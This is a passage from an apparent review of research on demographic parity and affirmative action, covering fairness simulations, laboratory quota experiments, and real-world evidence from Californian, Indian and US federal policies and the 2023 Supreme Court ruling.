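Scher and colleagues measured the gap only among people still looking for work, which can make progress look greater than it is. In the biased market, helping only people with good prospects reduced the gap, even though the service ignored group membership. The gap narrowed because the more skilled members of A found jobs and left the pool, lowering the average skill of those who remained.

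### Hiring when the employer undervalues B

Parity can help an employer whose interviews underestimate group B. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) models an employer who pays to interview candidates one at a time. Each interview gives a signal of the candidate's quality, and in the simulations the signal for a B candidate is a fixed fraction of their true quality. The parity rule requires the same expected number of hires from each group, which means equal acceptance rates if the groups are the same size.

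The study calculates the employer's gain in two ways, from the signals, which it calls short-term utility, and from true quality, which it calls long-term utility. Long-term utility reflects what the employer learns after hiring. The candidates do not change, and there are no later rounds in which the population responds.

For example, suppose each group has four candidates with true qualities of 10, 8, 6 and 5. The employer has four places, and each hire uses interview time valued at 4.5. For simplicity, suppose the employer already knows what signal each candidate will give.

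| B's signals as a share of true quality | Policy | Hired from A and B | Gain by signals | Gain by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No rule | 3 and 1 | 13.0 | 16 |
| 70% | Parity | 2 and 2 | 12.6 | 18 |
| 10% | No rule | 4 and 0 | 11.0 | 11 |
| 10% | Parity | 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 11 |

With the milder bias, parity replaces A's third candidate with B's second. This lowers the employer's apparent gain by 0.4 but raises its true gain by 2. With the severe bias, B's second candidate appears to be worth only 0.8, so the employer leaves two places empty. Filling them with the next candidate from each group would have raised the true gain to 18.

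Aminian and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Parity only slightly reduced the employer's gain as measured by the signals, even with moderate bias, and could increase the gain in true quality. With severe bias, the employer might leave places empty to satisfy the rule, and a more lenient quota could avoid this. The benefit depends on the assumption that B's candidates are as good as A's. If B's low signals were accurate, parity would reduce the employer's gain on both measures.

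The best parity policy in this model raises the value of every candidate from B by a fixed amount and lowers the value of every candidate from A by the same amount. This preserves the ranking within each group. Parity has to hold only on average, so an employer could hire unequal numbers from the two groups in a single search and still satisfy it.

### Police patrols in Baltimore

Results can also depend on when a simulation stops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated police patrols in Baltimore for 300 days. Hot spots policing sends officers to places with high recorded crime, while predictive policing uses more complex models to forecast where crime will occur. Both can create a feedback loop, because officers discover more crime where they patrol and the system learns from those records.

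The researchers measured the difference in police presence between black and white neighbourhoods but did not require equal shares. On average over the 300 days, predictive policing was less biased than hot spots policing, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. In some versions, the feedback sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, whereas in an earlier simulation of Oakland, predictive policing concentrated patrols in minority areas.

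### What comes from data and what researchers assume

Dankloff and colleagues, Aminian and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues all used artificial populations, with no data about real people. The credit-score study, *Simulating Eutopia* and the three simulations in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* used real data for the starting population, but the researchers chose how people would respond to decisions. An accurate starting population would not make those assumed responses realistic.

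The assumed effect of a default can determine whether a group's average score rises or falls. In the decision-tree run described above, about 35% of the black group repaid a loan and 43% defaulted. If each default removes 150 points, the group's average score falls by 38 points. If a default has no effect, as *Simulating Eutopia* assumes for wealth, the same loans raise the average by 26 points. The credit data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

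Simulation is better suited to finding which assumptions affect a conclusion. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* ran Google's lending simulator with three settings and added a term that lets qualifications change for reasons unrelated to the bank's decisions. *FairSense* (2025) varies many parameters to see which most affect long-term fairness. In its lending simulation, the bank's policy and its payoffs both mattered.

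*FairSense* acknowledges that its results are only as valid as its model of the environment. It took the parameters and dynamics for its lending simulation from existing studies, then compared the results with earlier analyses, including Liu and colleagues' work on the same data. When simulations share data and assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them describes real borrowers. Stronger evidence would have to come from observing how people behave after they are accepted or rejected.

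## Experiments with human participants

The models disagree about what people do when a rule makes acceptance easier for group B. Members who had no realistic chance may start trying, while those who can now get in without qualifying may stop. Experimenters can observe the response directly by giving people a task, varying the rule for allocating rewards and measuring effort. In contests for a limited number of prizes, quotas and bonuses mostly increased the effort of the people they favoured. The results are less clear when a quota lets people get the reward without qualifying for it.

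### Competing for reserved prizes

In *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2014) tested a rule that amounts to demographic parity with a fixed number of places. They ran a mathematics contest for 992 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at ten schools in Utah. They paired grade 5 with grade 6, and grade 7 with grade 8. The younger grade in each pair represented group B, because its pupils had received a year less of mathematics teaching.

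The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of two contests. In the open contest, both grades competed together and the top 30% won cash prizes of $4 to $34. In the quota contest, each grade competed separately for a proportional share of the prizes, so 30% of each grade won. Pupils took a practice test, learned which contest they were in, and had ten days to study before the final exam. A website with 125 practice problems recorded who used it and for how long.

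The table shows the estimated effect of the quota. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the quota had no effect.

| Outcome | Younger grades | Older grades |
|---|---|---|
| Share who used the website | +8.7 points (p = 0.009) | +4.0 points (p = 0.12) |
| Time on the website, averaged over all pupils | +5.5 minutes (p = 0.046) | +0.5 minutes (p = 0.82) |
| Exam score, out of 25 | +0.62 (p = 0.03) | −0.09 (p = 0.68) |

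Website use among the younger pupils rose from about 7% to 16%. Their exam scores rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.06 to 1.19 points. The older pupils had a lower chance of winning a prize, but their effort and scores did not clearly change. The average score across all pupils was about the same in both contests.

Extra study on the website probably explains only part of the younger pupils' gain. If the whole gain came from the additional 8.7% who logged on, each of them would have had to score about seven points higher on an exam where the average was below nine. Pupils may also have studied elsewhere or, as Cotton and colleagues acknowledge, concentrated harder during the exam. Absences are unlikely to explain the result. Among the younger pupils, 17% missed the final exam in the open contest, against 11% in the quota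 contest, and those absentees had weaker practice scores, so their absence if anything made the open contest look better.

In theory, a quota should discourage B's strongest members, because they would have won anyway. The journal version, *Affirmative action and human capital investment* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2022), reports this pattern among the pupils the quota favoured. Scores fell for the most able, while most of the others studied more and did better.

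Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2009), in *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, found something similar using bonuses instead of a quota. They matched 336 pupils aged 10 to 13 from two private schools in Barcelona, only one of which taught sudoku in mathematics lessons. Each pupil had 30 minutes to solve more small sudokus than an unseen rival from the other school, and the winner received a €7 book voucher. In some versions, the untrained pupils got a head start of 8 or 20 solved puzzles. In others, they were credited with an extra puzzle for every one or two they solved.

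Across the four bonus schemes combined, untrained pupils won 51% of all possible pairings, so the two schools had nearly equal success rates. The bonuses improved the untrained pupils' performance whatever their ability. Trained pupils of low or average ability also did better, perhaps because they faced stronger competition, but the best trained pupils did worse. The bonuses moderately lowered the average number of puzzles that winners solved. In the published version, Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel report no significant loss of performance in either group.

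The size of the bonus probably matters. Calsamiglia and colleagues used pilot tests to choose bonuses that would roughly even the odds. They describe an earlier laboratory experiment by Schotter and Weigelt in which affirmative action could raise or lower performance, depending on the size of the disadvantage and the compensation.

Both school contests measured effort before the decision, but neither could test the leg-up effect, which is what acceptance does for a person afterwards, because a cash prize or a book voucher does not teach mathematics as a university place might. The stakes were also small and the preparation short. Cotton and colleagues say that their experiment cannot show how strong the effect on effort would be over the years students spend preparing for university.

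### Deciding whether to compete

A quota can also change who applies. Niederle, Segal and Vesterlund (2013), in *How Costly Is Diversity?*, studied 42 women and 42 men in a Harvard Business School laboratory, in groups of three women and three men. Participants had five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could. They chose between earning 50 cents per correct answer and entering a tournament, which paid the top two of the six $1.50 per correct answer and the others nothing. They then chose again under a quota that required at least one of the two winners to be a woman.

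| | Women, no quota | Women, quota | Men, no quota | Men, quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would expect to earn more by entering | 28.6% | 40.5% | 50.0% | 38.1% |
| Entered | 31.0% | 83.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% |

Without the quota, all the men who could expect to earn more in the tournament entered it, but only a third of the women in the same position did. Under the quota, all of the women in that position entered. Women's entry rose by far more than their improved odds would justify. Niederle and colleagues attribute this partly to women competing mainly against other women, which made them more confident and more willing to compete.

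An employer who overlooked this response would greatly overestimate how far the quota would lower the hiring standard. Without the quota, 23 people who could solve at least 15 problems entered, and about a quarter of them were women. To hire 23 people from that applicant pool and have women make up at least half of those hired, the employer would have had to lower the standard from 15 problems to 10. Once people had responded to the quota, 22 entrants met the original standard and half of them were women, so the employer could have hired them all.

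This depended on capable women having stayed out. If every qualified member of B were already applying, a quota could not draw in more, and the employer would have to lower the standard or leave places empty.

Niederle and colleagues had no comparison group that made the choice twice without a quota. Everyone faced the ordinary tournament first, so practice may have contributed to the change. The instructions also used the words "affirmative action", which may have encouraged women to enter. However, Niederle and colleagues note that Balafoutas and Sutter replicated the quota results using the same design.

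### When people can get the job without qualifying

In these contests, a member of B still had to beat another contestant to win. In Coate and Loury's model, good jobs are not scarce, and parity can lead to the patronizing equilibrium, in which few members of B qualify.

The laboratory test mentioned earlier was published as *Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008). It easily reproduced most features of the favourable outcome, in which the stereotype disappears. In the patronizing case, however, participants did not behave as the model predicts.

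Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, extended the test to a case in which the quota was expected to make B less qualified than before, and then removed the quota. All 90 participants, students in Melbourne, played members of B, while a computer played the employers and the members of A. The computer applied no quota for ten rounds, a quota of equal acceptance rates for fifteen, and no quota for another ten.

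In each round, students learned how many points it would cost to become qualified, from 0 to 100, and decided whether to invest. The better job was worth 100 points more than the other. During the quota, the computer updated the employers' opinion of B based on how many students had invested in the previous round. The instructions described an "investment game" without mentioning groups or a quota, so students could notice only that their chances of getting the job had changed.

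The experiment had three versions, which differed in the share of each group that employers initially believed to be qualified. The table gives the share of students who invested, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Initial beliefs about A and B | Before the quota | During the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| 80% and 10% | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
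| 80% and 40% | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

Students invested more than the model predicts in every cell. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people may try harder simply because their situation has changed or because someone is watching. Investment initially rose after five of the six rule changes, but these increases tended to fade.

Investment tended to decline over the rounds under any rule, so the quota's estimated effect depends on how one accounts for that decline. Under the quota, raw investment rates rose by 6 points in the first version and fell by 5 and 13 points in the other two. Feltovich and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. Compared with that estimate, the quota raised investment in the first two versions and had no detectable effect in the third, where the model predicts a fall.

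The adjusted estimates are not clearly better than the raw ones. No group played all the rounds without a quota, so the adjustment projects a trend from the ten rounds before the quota onto the next fifteen. In the third version, the raw rate was not falling before the quota. It averaged 59% over those ten rounds and 63% in the last three of them, and a decline appears only after adjusting for the costs that students happened to draw. In the last three rounds of the quota, the rate was 38%. The experiment therefore does not settle whether parity can discourage people as Coate and Loury predict.

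### After the rule ends

When Feltovich and colleagues removed the quota, they found no significant change in investment in the first version, a temporary rise in the second and a lasting rise in the third, after adjusting for trends. The model instead predicts a fall in the second version, because employers should return to rejecting most of B.

*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports a less encouraging result when people also played the employers. The 268 participants, at the University of California, Irvine, acted as employers or workers for 40 or 50 rounds. The computer gave each worker a colour, which the employer could see. Workers decided whether to train and employers decided whether to hire, without knowing each other's choice.

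For the first ten rounds, training cost workers of one colour (group B) so much that it was never worthwhile. The researchers then gave both groups the same costs. The groups now differed only in their history, which everyone could see as running averages, but B's members still trained less and employers still hired fewer of them.

Next, the researchers paid employers a subsidy for each worker hired from B. This roughly equalised the hiring rates or reversed the gap, although the subsidy was not a parity rule, since employers could ignore it. The table gives the rates for A and then B. "Before" refers to the rounds with equal costs and no subsidy.

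| Subsidy per hire | Outcome | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | Hired | 89%, 52% | 73%, 70% | 72%, 42% |
| | Trained | 86%, 50% | 76%, 65% | 80%, 48% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | Hired | 90%, 54% | 72%, 86% | 78%, 52% |
| | Trained | 89%, 58% | 78%, 69% | 83%, 59% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | Hired | 83%, 63% | 69%, 85% | 71%, 63% |
| | Trained | 83%, 75% | 74%, 88% | 80%, 67% |

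After ten rounds of either subsidy, B's hiring rate fell back to its old level or below. This happened even with the larger subsidy, which made hiring from B profitable whether or not the worker had trained.

Dianat and colleagues conclude that the longer policy had somewhat more lasting effects, but the evidence is weak. Employers hired 63% of workers from B both before and after the policy. The hiring gap narrowed from 20 points to 8 only because employers hired fewer workers from A. B's training rate ended lower than it began. The sessions with the longer policy also started with less discrimination than the others.

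In this experiment, group B trained more during the policy and mostly less afterwards, whereas Feltovich and colleagues found some increases after the quota ended. The payoffs help explain the difference. Dianat and colleagues gave workers the strongest incentive to train when they were certain of being hired. In Coate and Loury's model, workers who are certain of being hired have no incentive to train, because the job pays everyone the same.

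Neither laboratory experiment reproduced the full feedback loop from one round to the next. Participants made a new decision about whether to invest in every round, so earlier training did not make them more skilled, and they passed no advantage on to a new generation. A colour on a screen also carries little of the stigma attached to many real groups. Dianat and colleagues cite work by Bracha, Cohen and Conell-Price suggesting that affirmative action can hurt women's performance by reminding them of negative stereotypes. Cotton and colleagues deliberately excluded such effects by using school grades as their groups.

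Dianat and colleagues also asked employers in each round how likely the worker was to have trained. Without a subsidy, hiring paid only if that chance was at least two-thirds. Employers' stated beliefs about B changed little when the subsidy began or ended. During the ten-round policies, their beliefs were high enough to justify hiring B's members without the subsidy in only 42% to 47% of encounters, compared with 67% during the longer policy. Employers had changed whom they hired, but they had not become confident enough in B to keep doing so after the subsidy ended.

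A lack of data does not explain this, because employers learned after every round whether the worker had trained, even if they had not hired that worker. The experiment therefore could not test whether parity changes employers' beliefs by showing them outcomes they would otherwise miss.

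## What happened when real quotas and parity rules were introduced or withdrawn

Real quotas, unlike laboratory experiments, have influenced what people study and where they work, sometimes for decades. Researchers can use them to check whether acceptance helps people who would otherwise have been rejected, whether better odds of acceptance lead people to prepare more, and whether any gains last after the rule ends. But governments rarely introduce these policies at random, so most estimates depend on finding a good comparison group.

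### How close real policies come to parity

None of the policies in the table requires equal acceptance rates.

| Policy | What the rule does | How it differs from demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| University of California admissions before 1998 | Sets lower thresholds for under-represented groups | Nothing makes the acceptance rates match |
| Indian colleges and government jobs | Reserves a share of places for disadvantaged castes | Fixes the share of places, not the share of applicants accepted |
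| US federal contractors | Sets goals and timetables for hiring minorities | Gives employers a target, not a required rate |
| Indian village and city councils | Lets only women stand for certain seats, one election at a time | Excludes men from some seats and leaves the others open |

Reserved places produce parity only if the group's share of places matches its share of applicants. India reserves 27% of places in centrally funded colleges for a group of castes called Other Backward Classes. Suppose one of these colleges has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 400 of them from these castes. If applicants from these castes fill only the reserved places, the college accepts 6.8% of them and 12.2% of everyone else.

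American law leaves little room for strict parity. In guidelines adopted in 1978, federal agencies told employers to treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer accepts 50% of A, any rate below 40% for B counts as such evidence. The guidelines therefore allow some gaps that parity would rule out, and an employer can defend a larger gap by showing that its test is related to the job. The law is stricter about group-specific thresholds, the usual way to reach parity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex.

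In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, which cover practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. The order did not repeal the statute that lets workers sue over such practices.

### Does a place at a selective university help?

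According to the mismatch hypothesis, students admitted through a preference would do better at a less selective university, where their classmates' preparation is closer to their own. In the models' terms, acceptance would make them less likely to be qualified later. But unlike a rejected borrower in the lending models, a rejected student usually gets a place elsewhere, so the question is which university serves the student better.

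California voters approved Proposition 209, which ended racial preferences at the state's public universities from the autumn of 1998. Until then, the University of California, Berkeley had used one set of thresholds for under-represented groups and another for everyone else. It ranked applicants on an academic index of grades and test scores with a maximum of 8,000. In one year it guaranteed admission to applicants above 7,150, or above 6,500 for under-represented groups. It rejected most applicants below 7,000, or below 6,000 for under-represented groups, and staff read the applications in between.

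*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) follows every Californian who applied to the University of California as a first-year student between 1994 and 2002, linking their applications to national degree records and their later wages in California. It mainly estimates how outcomes changed after Proposition 209 banned affirmative action for under-represented applicants, nearly all Black or Hispanic, by comparing them with white and Asian applicants with similar grades and test scores.

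| Outcome | Estimated effect of the ban on under-represented applicants |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at one of the three most selective campuses | −7.6 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree within six years | Between −1.7 and +0.3 points (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, for the quarter with the lowest academic index | −4.3 points |
| Earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | −1.0 point |
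| Earned a graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average wage between ages 24 and 34 | −5% |

The graduation rate fell most among the least-prepared students, although the mismatch hypothesis predicts that they would gain most from the ban. The figures average over all under-represented applicants, many of whom would have attended the same university with or without the ban, so the effect on those who had to go elsewhere was probably much larger.

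The wage result is less secure than the results on degrees. Under-represented applicants' wages were already falling relative to the comparison group's before 1998, so the estimate depends on what is assumed about that trend. Bleemer therefore ranked each applicant's wage among those of college-educated Californians of the same ethnicity. This removed the earlier trend and left a drop of about one percentile, or roughly $1,900 a year. The drop appears only among Hispanic applicants. Black applicants' wages did not detectably decline, even though they lost at least as much in university quality. That estimate is imprecise because there were fewer Black applicants.

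The ban also affected the comparison group, because some white and Asian applicants took the places that became available. Bleemer calculates that their gains could account for up to a fifth of the estimates. To estimate how much such applicants gained from admission, he examined 6,086 applicants to Berkeley who were not from an under-represented group and whose index was close to the threshold for guaranteed admission. Almost all of those just above the threshold were admitted, compared with about half of those just below. The two groups later had similar degrees and wages, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission.

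If the students admitted because of the preference gained more from a place at Berkeley than the students they displaced would have, the preference increased the total benefit from a fixed number of places. In their model, Paaßen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the total is the same whoever gets in.

### The evidence for mismatch

The main evidence on the other side concerns science degrees. Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz (2016), in *University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields*, studied about 69,000 students who entered the University of California between 1995 and 1997, when preferences were still legal. Among those who planned to major in science, 24.6% of minority students earned a science degree within five years, compared with 43.9% of other students. Preparation also differed greatly. At Berkeley, the median admitted minority student had a preparation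 score at the seventh percentile of other admitted students.

Arcidiacono and his co-authors estimated how students with the same preparation would have fared at different campuses, using the list of campuses that had accepted or rejected each student to adjust for differences that grades and scores miss. They found mismatch in science, where less-prepared minority students at the top campuses would have been more likely to earn a degree at a lower-ranked one. But in other subjects, higher-ranked campuses were better at graduating students at almost every level of preparation.

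These estimates predict what would happen if students moved to other campuses, whereas Bleemer observed what happened when the ban moved them. After the ban, science degrees became less common among under-represented applicants, and students' grades and persistence in introductory science courses did not measurably change. The prediction could have been wrong if students at different campuses differed in ways their applications did not show. Arcidiacono and colleagues also count only degrees from the student's own campus, so a student who transferred and graduated elsewhere counts as not having graduated.

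A second dispute is about overall graduation rates. *Affirmative action and university fit*, an earlier study of Proposition 209 by Arcidiacono and other co-authors, found that minority graduation rates at the university rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. It attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses.

A graduation rate can rise without anyone's prospects improving. Suppose a university has 50 well-prepared students from B, of whom 80% graduate, and 50 less-prepared ones, of whom 50% graduate. The overall rate is 65%. If the university admits only half as many less-prepared students, the rate rises to 70%, although each admitted student is as likely to graduate as before. This is the selective-labels problem again, because the university's records omit the students it turned away. Researchers can adjust for preparation, but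 the earlier study had only coarse categories of grades and test scores. When Bleemer used exact figures instead, the improvement disappeared.

Richard Sander, a law professor and critic of affirmative action, called Bleemer's findings "demonstrably wrong" and objected that the university would not release the data behind them, according to The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities but won't release data*. Bleemer worked for the university as a researcher during the study, which makes outside checks more valuable. The Civil Rights Project replied in a review that Sander's figures described students who had enrolled at the university, so they did not address estimates based on tracking applicants wherever they went.

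A preference could harm some students through mismatch and still increase the number who succeed. Rothstein and Yoon (2008), in *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions*, found that moderate mismatch was possible among the law students with the weakest credentials. When they simulated admissions without preferences, some students who would otherwise have failed the bar exam passed it, but law schools excluded far more Black applicants who could have succeeded, and the number of new Black lawyers fell dramatically. Parity had a similarly mixed effect in Liu and colleagues' lending example, where it increased both the number of people who gained from a loan and the number who defaulted.

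On balance, the Californian evidence suggests that preferences helped the average student they admitted, though their effect on science degrees is still disputed. This evidence is a poor guide to lending, because a student who struggles at Berkeley may still graduate or transfer, while a borrower who defaults gets a record that later lenders can see.

### Do better odds lead people to prepare more?

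Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium arises when members of group B can get the job without qualifying for it. India's quotas work differently. Someone who left school too early can't take up a reserved college place or government job, so the quota raises the reward for staying in school.

Khanna (2020), in *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?*, estimates that these quotas led the average student from an eligible group to stay in school about 0.8 years longer. The study compares students by eligibility, by their age when the policy began, and by how strongly their state applied it. The comparison would be misleading if states with stronger quotas also gave the eligible groups other help with schooling in the same years.

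Two other Indian studies have similar findings. Cassan (2019), in *Affirmative action, education and gender*, finds that policies for the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded castes, raised educational attainment, mainly in literacy and secondary schooling. At these early stages, a quota could affect students only through their expectations or through other help that came with it. Bhattacharjee (2018), in *Spillovers in Affirmative Action*, studied the 27% quota that India introduced in its central colleges in 2008. College enrolment among the eligible castes rose by 2.9 percentage points more than among other groups. Some of that increase came directly from the reserved places, and that part is not evidence of greater effort.

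A 2003 US Supreme Court ruling allowed universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to resume racial preferences that earlier bans had stopped. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (2024), Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté used this reversal to measure how school pupils responded. National data on the SAT, a college entrance exam, showed positive effects on both white and under-represented students. In Texas, where the researchers had more detailed records, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Because white students seem to have improved too, the narrower gaps may understate how much minority students gained.

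The gains in Texas were concentrated among minority students in the top half of the test-score distribution. A preference at a selective university raises the reward for studying most for these students, so the pattern fits the economic models. But it also means that the policy did little for pupils too far behind to benefit. The study's main weakness is that only three states changed their rules, so anything else that affected their schools after 2003 could distort the result. An earlier version, *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital* (2019), explains that the study compares them with states the ruling did not affect.

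These results agree with those from the Utah mathematics contest, where reserving prizes for younger pupils increased their effort without clearly discouraging older ones. Places at selective colleges are limited, as the prizes were, so neither setting tests the case that worried Coate and Loury.

Preferences also affect who applies. Bleemer estimates that after Proposition 209 the University of California received about 250 fewer applications a year from Black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students, a fall of 12–13%. Almost 80% of these missing applicants would probably have been admitted to at least one campus. This contradicts earlier research by Card and Krueger, which suggested that only students with little chance of admission stopped applying. That research inferred applications from where students sent their test scores. Bleemer replicated its result, but it reversed when he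 counted actual applications.

Enrolment of under-represented students at the university fell by about 800 a year, or 14%, and a drop in applications accounts for roughly 450 of them. Acceptance rates alone would not include these 450 students, because they never applied. The estimate assumes that the academic strength of each school's graduates stayed the same within each ethnic group, so that a fall in applications reflects a change in behaviour.

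### Gains that outlasted the rule

In some of the models, a temporary parity rule can move the groups to lasting equality. The most favourable real evidence for this comes from employers. In 1965 President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to take affirmative action in employment. Carmody (2017) explains in *Affirmative Action, On and Off* that larger contractors had to set goals and timetables for hiring minorities.

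Workplaces came under this rule when their company won a contract and left it when the contract ended. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) compared workplaces that entered or left at different times. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rule stopped applying.

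Miller argues that the rule led employers to screen applicants better, and that they kept the better methods afterwards. This resembles the economic models in which a quota gives an employer a reason to find out which members of B are qualified. In the laboratory experiment by Dianat and colleagues, by contrast, employers mostly returned to their old habits once a subsidy ended. Those employers could see only a worker's colour and the groups' past record, so they had no better screening method to adopt.

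The main doubt is whether the rule had really ended for these companies. A former contractor that hoped to win another contract would have had a reason to keep recruiting minorities. Companies that seek federal work may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring.

The effect may also have been limited to the period Miller studied. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* applied a method based on Miller's to the years 2000 to 2014, using census data that link workers to employers. It found that winning a contract had no effect on hiring or on any minority group's share of employment. Weaker enforcement could explain the change, as could earlier improvements in hiring that left less room for the rule to increase minority employment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the rule for all contractors at once and left no workplaces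 still under it for comparison.

### Women's seats in Mumbai and in the villages

Indian local elections make it easier to isolate a quota's effect, because officials often choose the reserved seats by lottery and lift the reservation at a later election. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, studied Mumbai and found that a woman was about five times as likely to win an unreserved seat if it had been reserved for women at the previous election. The data suggest that this happened because the quota brought in women who could win again without it, and because parties learned that women could win.

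The Mumbai result does not extend to the countryside. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, examined elections for the heads of more than 25,000 village councils in two northern states between 2005 and 2021. They found far smaller effects than in Mumbai, where they put the effect at about 18 percentage points. Together with the fivefold ratio, that implies women won about 22% of previously reserved seats in Mumbai and 4–5% of the others.

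| State | Effect of a previous reservation on women's chance of winning an open seat |
|---|---|
| Rajasthan, 2005 to 2010 | +1 point, not statistically significant |
| Rajasthan, 2010 to 2015 | −2 to −3 points |
| Rajasthan, 2015 to 2020 | 0 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2005 to 2010 | +2 points |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2010 to 2015 | +1 point |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2015 to 2021 | +4 points |

The samples were large enough to pick up effects of two to four points, so the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Mumbai's. Reserving the same seat in several elections did not produce a steadily growing effect either.

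The largest estimate, from Uttar Pradesh, is the least reliable because officials there assigned reservations by a rule based on population, and by 2015 the reserved villages differed noticeably in size from the others. The estimate stayed at four points after the researchers adjusted for this difference. In Rajasthan, reservations began to rotate strongly after 2010, and the researchers attribute the negative estimate to that change rather than to a backlash against women.

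To find out why so little lasted, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood had callers phone about 1,000 elected council heads in Rajasthan. In seats reserved for women, the elected woman answered 9% of the calls that someone picked up, and male relatives answered 85%. Most people who answered in her place refused to pass her the phone. In open seats, the elected head answered 76% of the time. The lower rate of mobile phone ownership among rural women is unlikely to explain the 9% figure alone, because 57% of rural women aged 15 to 49 own one.

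If voters deal with a woman's husband or son instead of her, a quota cannot correct their beliefs about women in office, and she cannot gain the experience that might help her win again. The rule produces acceptance but blocks both the leg-up effect and the learning that could follow from it. The problem also occurs without quotas. Among the few women in the sample who had won open seats, only 5 of the 32 whose phones were answered took the call themselves.

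Quotas may be more likely to have a lasting effect in cities. In Jaipur, the capital of Rajasthan, 32% of answered calls to reserved seats reached the elected woman. But other research on Indian local politics finds limited change. Turnbull (2019) reports that quotas have not led women to compete widely for open seats, although parties are more willing to nominate a woman in a ward that a woman previously represented.

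### After universities dropped racial preferences

University admissions provide the clearest cases of gains that did not last once the policy ended. The University of California had used affirmative action since 1964, and when it stopped in 1998, admissions of under-represented students fell immediately. The decline affected every campus, especially Berkeley and Los Angeles, according to the University of California Office of the President. Three decades of preferences had not made the groups similar enough for the university to admit them at the same rates without affirmative action.

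The university had less to learn about its applicants than Miller's employers did, because it already had detailed grades and test scores for each one. Its preferences therefore did not mainly correct a mistaken belief about who was qualified. When the preferences ended, the university returned to ranking applicants on scores that still differed between the groups. The preferences may have improved students' later lives, but any benefit to the next generation's test scores would take decades to appear and would be hard to separate from other changes.

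The 2023 Supreme Court ruling extended the ban on race-conscious admissions to the whole country. In the first class admitted afterwards, under-represented students who had scored above 1300 on the SAT were up to 10 percentage points less likely to enter a highly selective college, according to a summary of research by FutureEd. Those colleges enrolled about 2,800 fewer under-represented students and 2,150 more students from other groups.

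The Hechinger Report's *After affirmative action takeaways and puzzles from college admissions data* notes that more Black and Hispanic students entered four-year universities in 2024 than in 2023, but Black enrolment fell or stayed level at nearly all of the 85 most selective colleges. A study of more than 3,000 institutions likewise found the sharpest changes at the most selective ones, according to Insight Into Academia's *New Data Show Shifting Enrollment Patterns After End of Race-Conscious Admissions*. This resembles the pattern in California, where students who lost places at Berkeley moved to less selective universities instead of leaving higher education.

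The decline at selective colleges continued into the autumn of 2025. *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025), an Associated Press article, covers 20 of them. At almost all of them, Black students made up a smaller share of the entering class than in 2023, and at some the share was as low as 2%.

The figures for 2026 are more mixed. Black students' share of the entering class fell at Harvard and Yale but rose at Princeton and Columbia (Cane, 2026, *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale*). Black and Hispanic enrolment fell again at Johns Hopkins (Wolfe, 2026, *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University*). The Black share fell from 7% to 5% in a year at Duke (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026, *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*), but rose from 3% to 9% in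 two years at Amherst (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026, *Black First-Year Enrollments Are Up at Amherst College*). Amherst is a small college, so a few dozen students could account for the change.

These numbers cover students who enrolled, not who applied or what share of each group a college accepted, so they cannot show whether acceptance rates moved towards or away from parity. They also depend on how many students report their race, and comparing one year with another cannot separate the ruling's effect from that of other changes.

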